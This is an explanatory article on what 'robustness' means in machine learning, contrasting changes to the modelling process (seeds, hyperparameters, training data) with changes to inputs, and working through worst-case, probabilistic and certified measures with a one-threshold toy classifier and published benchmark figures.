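# Definitions of robustness in machine learning: changing the modelling process and changing the inputs

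## A classifier, its accuracy and the process that produces it

In machine learning, a result is robust if it stays nearly the same when something it depends on changes. For a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam, that result is usually accuracy, the share of test cases it labels correctly. Accuracy can change because the cases differ from earlier ones, or because someone builds the classifier again and gets a somewhat different one.

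Suppose a team trains an image classifier and reports an accuracy of 95%, and a colleague asks whether that result is robust. She may be asking whether the accuracy would hold up on noisier images, such as those from a cheaper camera. The team can test this by adding noise to its test images and running the existing classifier on them. She may also be asking whether the team would get the same accuracy if it retrained the classifier. To test that, the team keeps the test images unchanged and trains the classifier again, perhaps many times.

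Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, tested how accuracy changes when a network is retrained and when its inputs are altered. They used ResNet-18, a neural network with 18 layers, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Over ten training runs that differed only in their random choices, accuracy on photographs outside the training set was about 93%, with little variation between runs. When a fifth of the pixels in the test photographs were turned black or white at random, the accuracy of networks trained only on clean photographs fell to about 25%. Under a strong blur it fell to about 20%, where random guessing would get 10%. The same kind of network was therefore stable under retraining but much less accurate when its inputs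 were altered.

### Classifiers, parameters and accuracy

Detavernier and De Bock (*Robustness quantification*, 2025) define a classifier as a function from features to classes. A feature is a measurable property of a case, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. If x stands for the features of a case, y for its true class and f for the classifier, then f(x) is the class that the classifier assigns, and the classifier is right when f(x) = y. Detavernier and De Bock point out that a classifier usually can't be right about every case, because two cases can have the same features but different classes, and a function has to give both the same answer.

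The classifier f contains numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which class it assigns to each input x. A learning algorithm computes them from training data, a set of cases with known classes. For a neural network, the algorithm starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the network classifies most of the training cases correctly.

Hyperparameters are settings that a person or a search procedure chooses before the adjusting starts. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of the adjustment steps) of 0.01, batches of 128 photographs per step and 100 passes through the training data. Developers usually compare candidate settings on validation data, labelled cases that they keep apart from the rest. In this experiment, the researchers used 5,000 of the 50,000 training photographs as validation data to pick the best version of each network.

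Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the photographs are random. The computer makes these random choices with a generator that starts from a single number, the random seed. Changing only the seed gives a different set of parameters.

The test data, T, are labelled cases that play no part in training or in the choice of settings. They supply the accuracy:

accuracy(f, T) = (number of cases in T with f(x) = y) / (number of cases in T)

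*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, distinguishes this fraction from the probability that the classifier gets a future case right, which the fraction only estimates. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) models the error of the estimate by treating each test result as a coin toss. If a classifier has a true accuracy p and its errors on n test cases are independent, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from its average) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.95, this is 0.22 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 0.69 with 1,000, so the team's 95% is uncertain by about that much before anyone changes anything.

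Overall accuracy also averages over classes, and accuracy can differ a good deal between them. One ResNet-18 that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained for 100 passes had an overall accuracy of 92.89%, but it classified 96.5% of the cars correctly and only 83.7% of the cats.

### From data to accuracy

In order, these pieces form a chain:

S → S′ → θ = A(S′, λ, ξ) → f → accuracy(f, T)

S is the raw training data, and S′ is the same data after preparation, such as cropping, rescaling or filling in missing values. A is the learning algorithm, λ the hyperparameters and ξ the random seed. Running A on S′ with λ and ξ produces the parameters θ, which determine the classifier f. The modelling process is everything that leads to θ, including the earlier decisions about which classes to predict and which features to use.

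Bouthillier and colleagues describe nearly the same process but add a step for choosing hyperparameters. This is often a search that tries many values on random splits of the data, so chance affects both the search and the training run. They treat the final accuracy as one draw from a distribution. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, divides the process differently. His "training configuration" includes everything except the seed ξ, so the seed alone determines which of many possible classifiers training produces.

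A perturbation changes one link of the chain and leaves the other choices as they were.

| What changes | Place in the chain | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | S | preparation, A, λ, ξ, T |
| Data preparation | S → S′ | S, A, λ, ξ, T |
| Hyperparameters | λ | S, preparation, A, ξ, T |
| Random seed | ξ | S, preparation, A, λ, T |
| Parameters, after training | θ | the whole training run, T |
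| Test inputs | x in T | θ and therefore f; the true classes y |

A change to the test inputs is an input perturbation. The function f and the true classes stay the same, which assumes the change is mild enough that an image of a cat still shows a cat. Every other row is a process perturbation, which may produce a different classifier but leaves the test cases unchanged.

The same disturbance can change either the modelling process or the inputs, depending on whether it is added to the training or the test data. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested both cases with specks of black and white noise. When only the test photographs had the strongest noise, accuracy fell to about 25%. When only the training photographs had it, the networks still labelled about 91% of clean photographs correctly. By contrast, strong blur in the training photographs considerably reduced accuracy on clean ones.

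Deliberate attacks also change either the inputs or the modelling process. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes an attacker who alters the input x after training from one who poisons the training data, or plants a hidden trigger in it, before the learning algorithm runs.

A model's parameters can change without new training. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which concerns safety-critical software, lists among the threats to robustness the slight changes in weights when engineers move a model onto the device where it will run. Detavernier and De Bock directly perturb the probabilities that a classifier has learned. They also mention perturbing the training data, which changes the probabilities through the learning step.

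Researchers do not agree on how much of the table the word "robustness" covers. Zhang and colleagues apply it to nearly all of it. They define robustness as a system's correctness minus its correctness after a perturbation of any component (data, learning program or software framework). With the figures above, the difference is 93 − 25 = 68 points for specks in the test photographs and 93 − 91 = 2 points for specks in the training photographs, so a larger number means a less robust system. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, use the term only for changes in the input data. They use "reproducibility" for whether a repeated run leads to the same conclusions, and treat it as a property of the engineering process that supports the development of a robust model. The disagreement is partly about words, but it means that two papers can both report a "robust" classifier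 after measuring different things. A definition wide enough for both uses has to specify what must stay stable and what may change.

### Worst case, average and spread

Choosing a link and a set of allowed changes gives many accuracies instead of one. For example, one team's five training runs might give accuracies of 95, 95, 95, 95 and 85%. The average is 93%, the worst case is 85%, and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. If another team gets 93% on all five runs, its average is the same, but its worst case is 93% and its standard deviation is zero.

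Which of these figures matters depends on what the team can do about a bad outcome. The team can throw away a bad training run if its tests catch it, but not a noisy image that a customer sends.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes two standards of robustness to changed inputs. The worst-case standard is whether any harmful change exists within a given distance of the input, and the probabilistic standard is the proportion of changes that do harm. If one change in a million alters the predicted label, the input fails the worst-case standard but scores 99.9999% on the probabilistic one. Zhao links the worst case to security, where an attacker searches for a harmful change, and argues that in ordinary operation it is enough to keep the proportion below an acceptable level.

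Finding the worst case is harder than defining it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a classifier that withstands one attack may fail under a stronger one. A mathematical proof rules out such failures, but it often guarantees less robustness than the classifier has.

Average accuracy depends on which disturbances it includes. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) covers a pair of networks in which a small one passes difficult images to a larger one. The pair reaches 92.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy is between 38 and 58% under noise, depending on severity, and about 75 to 90% under simulated weather, so an average over all these disturbances would not represent its accuracy under either one.

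Jordan has the largest set of retraining runs, with 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from one configuration, each with its own seed. The mean accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Some seeds passed 95%, but a team that reported that accuracy for this configuration would have been reporting a lucky run.

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) plots all of these quantities together for 500 seeds, with a line for the mean, a band one standard deviation wide and a wider band from the lowest run to the highest. The wider band grows with the number of runs, because a new run can be better or worse than all the earlier ones. In Picard's experiment on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, 50 seeds gave a gap of 0.5 points between best and worst, five times the standard deviation of 0.1. In Jordan's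 60,000 runs the gap is about nine standard deviations.

The three kinds of summary (worst case, average and spread) can be nested. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on images of handwritten digits, each with a different seed. For each of 100 test digits, they tried to prove that no pixel change below a small limit could alter a network's answer, which is a worst-case question. The share of digits with such a proof is an average, and its spread across the ten networks was 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

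### A classifier with one threshold

Neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to follow a perturbation through them by hand. A classifier with a single parameter is small enough. It takes one feature x, a number, and compares it with a threshold t:

f(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and f(x) = 0 if x < t

The training data S are six points: 1, 2 and 3 belong to class 0, and 7, 8 and 9 to class 1. The learning algorithm finds the largest point of class 0 and the smallest point of class 1, which are 3 and 7, and puts the threshold halfway between them:

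t = (3 + 7) / 2 = 5

In the chain's notation, θ is the single number t. There is no preparation, so S′ = S, and no random step, so the seed has no effect. How far across the gap t sits, here halfway, is a hyperparameter.

The test data T are ten points, five in each class.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
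| f(x) with t = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier classifies all 10 test objects correctly, an accuracy of 100%. Six of the test values also occur in the training data, and these are simplest to think of as new objects with the same measurements. The other four (4, 4.6, 5.4 and 6) fall between 3 and 7, where there are no training data. The two nearest the threshold, 4.6 and 5.4, are each 0.4 away from it.

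## Robustness to changed inputs

The threshold classifier gets all ten test objects right, but the objects at 4.6 and 5.4 are only 0.4 from its threshold of 5. If the instrument that measures x can be off by as much as 0.5, it may read 5.1 for the object at 4.6, and the classifier will then misclassify it. Most definitions of robustness in machine learning concern changes of this kind. They hold the parameters, and therefore the function f, fixed and describe how changing x affects the labels. They differ in which changes to x they consider and in what has to stay the same.

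### Every change within a distance

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks with built-in guarantees, define robustness at a single input. A classifier f is ε-robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is a distance between inputs and ε is the largest change allowed. This property is called local robustness because it concerns the inputs near one particular input. For the threshold classifier, d is the difference between two numbers. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any single colour value, written ℓ∞, or the ordinary straight-line distance, written ℓ2. The true class doesn't appear in the definition, so a classifier can be robust at an input it labels wrongly.

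With ε = 0.5, the object at 4 can move up only to 4.5 and the object at 6 down only to 5.5, so both keep their labels. The object at 4.6 can reach 5.1 and the object at 5.4 can reach 4.9, so both can change labels. The classifier is therefore 0.5-robust at eight of the ten test objects.

Robust accuracy brings in the true class. On a test set, it is

robust accuracy(f, ε) = (number of cases in T with f(x) = y and f ε-robust at x) / (number of cases in T)

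The threshold classifier's robust accuracy is 8/10, or 80%, at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, 100%. At ε = 1.5 it is 60%, because the inputs 4 and 6 can cross the threshold too. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on classifiers built from decision trees, points out that robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy.

The harmful change may differ from case to case: 4.6 has to move up and 5.4 has to move down. Some formulas blur this. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give a common way of writing robustness against deliberate attack:

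min over small δ of P(f(x + δ) = y)

Taken literally, this applies the same shift δ to every input. With a shift of +0.5, the threshold classifier misclassifies only the input 4.6, and with a shift of −0.5 it misclassifies only 5.4, so the result would be 90% instead of 80%. Shifting every input together has the same effect as moving the threshold the other way, so this version is close to a change of parameters. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) avoids the ambiguity by counting an example as an error if any point within ε of it gets the wrong label. The share of examples counted as errors is 100% minus robust accuracy.

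### The average over many changes

A camera in fog does not search for the most harmful change to each picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore proposed two measures based on averages. Corruption robustness is the average, over a set of corruptions c weighted by how often they occur, of

P(f(c(x)) = y)

Perturbation robustness is the same kind of average over smaller changes e, but it compares the new label with the old one:

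P(f(e(x)) = f(x))

To estimate corruption robustness, they applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy image compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. To estimate perturbation robustness, they turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by gradually tilting or brightening it, and counted how often the predicted label changed between consecutive frames.

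*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is a random change within a given radius. Suppose the measuring instrument's error is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The object at 4.6 then gets the wrong label only when the error is at least 0.4, which happens a tenth of the time, so its probabilistic robustness is 0.9. The object at 5.4 also scores 0.9, and the other eight score 1. The average is 98%, whereas robust accuracy, which is based on the worst case, is 80%.

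The failure rate a team tolerates connects these two figures. If the team accepts inputs that fail up to 20% of the time, all ten objects pass. If it accepts at most 5%, eight pass, which is the worst-case count.

The gap between random and worst-case changes can be far larger in images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 13 training methods in a benchmark of 229 models, including a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Its accuracy fell from 94.85% to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods that search for harmful changes. When random noise moved each colour value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network kept the correct label 97.64% of the time.

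A small deliberate change can affect a classifier far more than random noise of the same size. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. A simple classifier might add them up, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and compare the total with a threshold. An attacker who may change each number by up to ε can push all of them in the harmful direction and shift the total by 3,072ε. Independent random changes drawn uniformly between −ε and ε mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their total is only 32ε. The attack therefore shifts the total 96 times as far as typical noise. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) explains theoretically how, with high-dimensional data, harmful changes can exist close to typical inputs even though random testing almost never finds one.

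Adversarial training, in which the learning algorithm trains on examples that an attack has already altered, improved both kinds of robustness in the benchmark. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 83.83% accuracy on clean photographs, 46.34% under AutoAttack and a probabilistic robustness of 99.63% at a radius of 0.03. The ordinary network's probabilistic robustness was lower, at 97.64%, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues average only over photographs that a network labels correctly without noise. Over all test photographs, the ordinary network is right both with and without noise about 92.6% of the time, and the adversarially trained one about 83.5%. At a radius of 0.12, the figures are about 44.6% for the ordinary network and 79.5% for the adversarially trained one. Which network is more robust to noise therefore depends on the amount of noise and on which photographs are included.

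### The correct label or the same label

Those denominators differ because the definitions require different things of the label. Local robustness and perturbation robustness require the same label as before, while robust accuracy, corruption robustness and probabilistic robustness require the correct label. Papers also use the terms differently. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) uses "stability" to mean that the label stays the same and "robustness" to mean that it stays the same and is correct, whereas Brau and colleagues use "robust" to mean only that the label stays the same.

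*A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) proposes two postulates about robustness. Under the first, robustness is independent of accuracy, and a classifier that always gives the same answer is maximally robust. Under the second, robustness depends only on the classifier and the classification problem, not on the tool used to measure it. The success rate of a particular attack is then an estimate of robustness, and a better attack can change the estimate without changing the robustness.

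To test the first postulate on the ten objects, let g be the classifier that assigns class 0 to everything. The averages below assume that the measuring error is uniformly distributed from −0.5 to 0.5.

| Measure | Threshold at 5 | Always class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Same label under every change up to 0.5 | 80% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Same label under random error, on average | 98% | 100% |
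| Correct label under random error, on average | 98% | 50% |

The classifier g is better than f when judged by the same label. When judged by the correct label, g is worse at smaller values of ε, but at ε = 2.5 the objects at 3 and 7 can also cross the threshold, and f's robust accuracy falls to 40% while g's stays at 50%.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* requires correct labels because a constant classifier is stable but has no predictive power, and so is useless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly give no credit to a model that is "robustly wrong", meaning that its wrong label stays the same under noise. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, say that measuring robustness makes no sense when a model fits its data badly.

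Tibo and colleagues do not recommend constant classifiers, but argue that accuracy and robustness are two objectives and that a combined score can rise because of either one. In the ImageNet experiment, for example, the error on undamaged photographs fell from 43.5% for AlexNet, a 2012 network, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50, and the standardised error on damaged photographs fell by 23%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change between the two generations of networks in how much the error rose from undamaged to damaged photographs. The newer networks did better on damaged photographs largely because they did better on all photographs.

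When nobody knows the correct label, it is also more useful to test whether the model's label stays the same. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, describe an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant challenges the decision, the insurer may want to show that slightly different details would have led to the same result, whether or not the result was right.

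A proposition by Tibo and colleagues relates the two objectives. If a classifier has accuracy α, a random change alters the true class with probability at most η, and the change alters the classifier's label with probability δ, then accuracy on the changed inputs is at least α − η − δ. For the threshold classifier under the measuring error, this lower bound is 1 − 0 − 0.02, or 98%. For g it is 0.5 − 0 − 0, or 50%. Stability therefore preserves the accuracy a classifier already has, which for g is only 50%.

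### When the true class changes too

Setting η to zero assumes that the object at 4.6 still belongs to class 0 when its value becomes 5.1. That is reasonable if the object hasn't changed and the reading is wrong. If the object has grown, and the true rule is that everything from 5 upwards belongs to class 1, then class 1 is the correct prediction.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of failure on a changed input. Under the first, a classifier fails when its new label differs from its old label. Under the second, it fails when the new label differs from the true class of the original input, and under the third, when it differs from the true class of the changed input. A classifier that matches the true rule exactly never fails under the third definition, but it can fail often under the other two. On the ten objects, with a true boundary at 5 and moves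 of up to 0.5, its robust accuracy under the first two definitions would be 80%, even though it labels every input correctly. The paper adopts the third definition, although the other two are easier to compute because the true class of a changed input is often unknown.

With a shifted distribution, even the original input disappears. Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy on cases from a different source:

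P(f(x) = y) for (x, y) drawn from a new distribution D′

The source might be another hospital, another camera or a later year. Suppose that at a second site the class 0 objects measure 3, 4, 4.6, 5.2 and 5.6, and the class 1 objects 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The classifier with its threshold at 5 classifies eight of the ten correctly. None of these objects is an altered version of one in T, so there is no earlier label to keep, and the predictions can be compared only with the correct labels.

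Robustness to attack and robustness to distribution shift overlap when the new distribution consists of altered versions of inputs from the old one. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) treat robustness to attack as the special case in which the shift stays within a set of small changes. Outside that case, local robustness guarantees little about data from a new source, which may lie far from anything in the test set.

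### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is robustness with a mathematical proof that no harmful change exists within a given distance. One way to get it is to limit how fast the classifier's score can change. The threshold classifier has the score F(x) = x − 5 and assigns class 1 when F(x) ≥ 0. F changes by exactly as much as x does, so its Lipschitz constant (the most that the output can change per unit of input) is 1. At 4.6 the score is −0.4, and no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the label. For a neural network, the constant is usually known only as an upper bound. A team that could show only that the constant was at most 3 would have to divide each distance by 3. It could then certify a radius of 0.13 at 4.6, and at ε = 0.5 it could certify six of the ten objects instead of eight. Certified accuracy is thus a lower limit on robust accuracy. A certificate also covers only stability,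 and Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong classifier with a certificate will stay wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

Exact verification of common neural networks is NP-complete, so in practice the computation required can grow very rapidly with network size. Researchers therefore accept looser bounds, average many noisy predictions to get a guarantee that holds with high probability, or build networks with a known Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used the last method for networks with one to two billion parameters.

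### Current results on images and text

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. In its main CIFAR-10 category, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The 98 models in that category averaged 87.49% accuracy on clean photographs and 53.44% under attack, and the most robust one reached 93.6% on clean photographs and 75.28% under attack. Bunzel's main concern is the loss of accuracy on clean photographs. The 98 models averaged 12.01 points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%, but part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. The average gap was 7.59 points when the models were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

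Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in colour, so benchmarks for language models use lists of edits that don't change the meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of multiple-choice questions, both in their original form and after edits such as typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks and paraphrases. Language-model and human judges found that 99.8% of the edited questions they checked still had all the information needed to answer them.

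For each group of edits, Romanou and colleagues reported the largest drop in accuracy that any edit in the group caused, averaged over the six tests. Typos and other changes to words lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. The six open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points. Padding the question with characters such as quotation marks lowered GPT-5's accuracy by less than one point but the smallest Llama model's by 21.6. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of comparisons. These drops fall between the average case and the worst case because they come from the worst edit for a whole test, while an attacker could choose a different edit for each question.

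The same study divides the variation in right and wrong answers into a part between questions, since some are harder than others, and a part within the same question under different edits. Its brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. The score was about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. Because it is a share, a more accurate model can have a higher brittleness score. If each of the ten objects appears three times, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the threshold classifier gets 28 of 30 cases right. Its only two errors occur under a shift, so its brittleness is 71%. The constant classifier g gets 15 of 30 right and has a brittleness of zero.

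Accuracy on clean questions poorly predicts these losses. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose, using 500 requests and one random set of typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy almost nine times as much as they reduced that of the later Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

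### Why this became the usual meaning

Research on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier err, made this sense of "robust" prominent. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could get past trained classifiers, including neural networks, by altering the inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that the literature often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably.

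Shared tests then made this meaning hard to change. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, Madry and colleagues set the limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 that became standard. AutoAttack's developers later re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the published robustness figures were nearly always too high, often by more than 10 points. RobustBench then used their test to rank models. Such a test is also easier to run because it needs only a finished classifier and some altered inputs, while a test of retraining may require many training runs, which few groups have the computing power to do for a large model.

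Robustness does not always refer to changed inputs. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings of the term in 274 medical studies. The most common, robustness to unintended changes in inputs, made up 27% of the extracted cases. Others include robustness to errors in training labels and to variation from choosing and training the model.

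No measure in this section can capture those last two. Scher and Trügler say that it does not matter for their method where the classifier comes from, and that someone could even have written it by hand. The second postulate of Tibo and colleagues also makes the classifier's origin irrelevant, since it defines robustness through the classifier and the problem alone. Suppose the learning algorithm had picked a random threshold between 3 and 7, instead of taking the midpoint, and happened to land on 5. The classifier would be the same function, with the same robust accuracy of 80%, the same 98% under random error and the same certificates. Another run might put the threshold at 3.5, which would misclassify the objects at 4 and 4.6 even with unchanged inputs.

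## A general definition: what must stay stable, and under which changes

A threshold of 3.5 lowers accuracy without any change in the test objects, so a definition that covers this case must let the modelling process change as well as the inputs. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) propose such a definition in *Beyond generalization*, starting from four failures that all count as a lack of robustness. One model diagnosed pneumonia partly from hooks visible at the edges of X-rays. Another graded eye disease as well as specialists, but could not grade many photographs taken in poor light in Thai clinics. A coloured patch in the scene disabled a self-driving car's motion detection. A lending model became unfair after a few months because better-off applicants had learned how to score well. Yet three influential textbooks have no index entry for robustness, and researchers who do define the term usually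 cover only one type of failure.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

In everyday speech, a coffee machine can simply be robust. Freiesleben and Grote find this hard to test, because it leaves open which situations the machine has to cope with. Their own definition has four parts. The target is what should stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy. The modifier is what changes, such as the light in a clinic or the random seed. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change in the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. As a formula:

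d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here T is the target (in earlier formulas, T was the test data), M is the modifier, D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d is a distance between two values of the target. When the target is accuracy, d can be the ordinary difference.

In the literature on causality, do(M = m) means that someone sets M to m, whatever M would otherwise have been, and lets everything that depends on M change accordingly. This differs from observing that M equals m. Suppose many teams train threshold classifiers, and the teams with the worst instruments happen to prefer a low threshold. Low-threshold classifiers will then have poor accuracy on average, but mostly because of the instruments. To find the accuracy under do(low threshold), one team has to keep its own instrument and data, lower the threshold and measure the accuracy again.

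Each row in the first section's table of changes is an intervention of this kind on one link of the chain from data to accuracy. If a team normally picks its hyperparameters by a search on validation data, do(λ = λ′) replaces the search result with λ′, and the team then trains and tests as before. do(θ = θ′) replaces the trained parameters with θ′, so the training data no longer influence the classifier. Robustness requires only that the target would stay stable if someone carried out the intervention, so a proof can establish robustness to changes that no one has tried.

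The threshold classifier has one hyperparameter, the position of the threshold in the gap between 3 and 7. If a is the fraction of the gap below the threshold, then

t = 3 + 4a

and the usual choice of a = 0.5 gives t = 5.

| a | t | Misclassified test objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4 and 4.6 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5 | none | 100% |
| 0.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 90% |
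| 0.8 | 6.2 | 5.4 and 6 | 80% |

Suppose the target is accuracy, the modifier is a, and the tolerance is 0.1, or ten percentage points. When a ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the threshold stays between 4.2 and 5.8 and at most one object is on the wrong side, so accuracy is robust. When a ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy is not robust, because two objects can be on the wrong side. The exact limits are just above 0.25 and 0.75.

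The same formula covers changes to the inputs. The modifier is now the error in each reading, and the trained classifier stays fixed at t = 5.

| Target | Modifier | Domain | Largest movement | Robust at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 | yes |
| Accuracy | a | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| Accuracy | a separate error in each reading | up to 0.3 either way | 0 | yes |
| Accuracy | a separate error in each reading | up to 0.5 either way | 0.2 | no |
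| Accuracy | one error shared by all readings | up to 0.5 either way | 0.1 | yes |
| Average accuracy under random error | largest possible error | 0 to 0.5 | 0.02 | yes |

The fourth row is the worst-case measure from the last section, which gave a robust accuracy of 80%. The last row is the probabilistic measure, which gave 98%. The formula always takes the worst change in the domain, but a team can still study an average by making that average the target.

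The definition also leaves the choice of distance to the user, which matters when the target involves chance. Jordan's 60,000 training runs differed only in the seed, and their best and worst accuracies were 1.4 points apart. If the target is a single run's accuracy and the modifier is the seed, a tolerance of 1.4 points covers all the runs, but a tolerance of half a point does not, whichever run is the starting point. If the target is the mean accuracy over all seeds, changing the seed can't affect it, so the modifier has to be something else, such as the learning rate.

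### Why the modifier has to come first

Freiesleben and Grote allow anything in the modelling process or in deployment to be a target or a modifier, as long as the modifier comes before the target. Suppose the target is the threshold t and the modifier is the test inputs. Training ended before anyone measured the test objects, so changing the test inputs cannot change t. The distance in the formula is then zero for every m, and t is only trivially robust. They say that when a target stays stable under every possible change to a modifier, the modifier is not a cause of the target.

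A deployed model can influence its own later inputs, which seems to break the rule about causal order, but the order is clear once the events are dated. For example, a hospital might use predictions about COVID-19 to decide whom to treat first. Patients who distrust algorithms may then go elsewhere, which changes the group of people the model is used on. January's predictions affect who comes in February, and those patients affect the model's accuracy in February.

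Accuracy comes last in the chain, so many modifiers can affect it. Freiesleben and Grote list the choice of features, the preparation and amount of data, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters, and they add that researchers usually study these with the deployment conditions held fixed. Most of their discussion, however, concerns changes in the data that a deployed model receives, and they present choices in the modelling process mainly as remedies. For example, a team might vary the backgrounds of its training X-rays so that the classifier will cope with a new scanner. Freiesleben and Grote leave out choices about the task, such as which classes to predict, because there is little research on them.

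A definition can also require stability in a model's individual predictions or in the explanations that people derive from it. With explanations, however, stability can be a bad sign. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but researchers found that some of these maps hardly depend on the model, so they explain little about what it has learned.

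### The stability principle

The statisticians Yu and Kumbier (2019) give a general account in *Veridical Data Science*. A data analysis involves many decisions, such as how to phrase the question, clean the data and choose an algorithm, and they worry that another competent analyst might decide differently and reach another conclusion. They propose three principles. Predictability means checking results against reality, usually by predicting new data. Computability means that the analysis is feasible with the available computers. Stability means that a result is acceptably consistent under appropriate perturbations of the data and of the model or algorithm.

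They write the result as a function of the data D and the model or algorithm λ. An analyst collects a set of altered data sets and a set Λ of alternative models, computes

result(D, λ) for every D in the first set and every λ in Λ

and summarises all these results with a stability metric. This can be the share of runs in which some feature turns out to matter, or an interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results. Before computing the interval, the analyst discards models that predict badly.

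Suppose a team begins with every value of a from 0 to 1. For each of the six training points, it trains on the other five, tests on that point, and discards any a that misclassifies it. Only the points 3 and 7 can be misclassified. Without 3, the threshold is 2 + 5a, which classifies 3 correctly only if a is above 0.2. Without 7, it is 3 + 5a, which classifies 7 correctly only if a is at most 0.8. The team keeps the values between these limits. On the ten test objects, a third of the remaining range gives 100% accuracy, half of it gives 90% and a sixth gives 80%, so the accuracy interval runs from 80% to 100%.

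| | Freiesleben and Grote | Yu and Kumbier |
|---|---|---|
| What should stay stable | the target | the stability target |
| What changes | the modifier: anything earlier in the process | the data, or the model or algorithm |
| Which changes count | the domain | appropriate perturbations |
| How much movement is allowed | a tolerance, which gives a yes or no | a metric, which the analyst compares with a threshold suited to the field |
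| Point of comparison | the original state | none: all results count alike |

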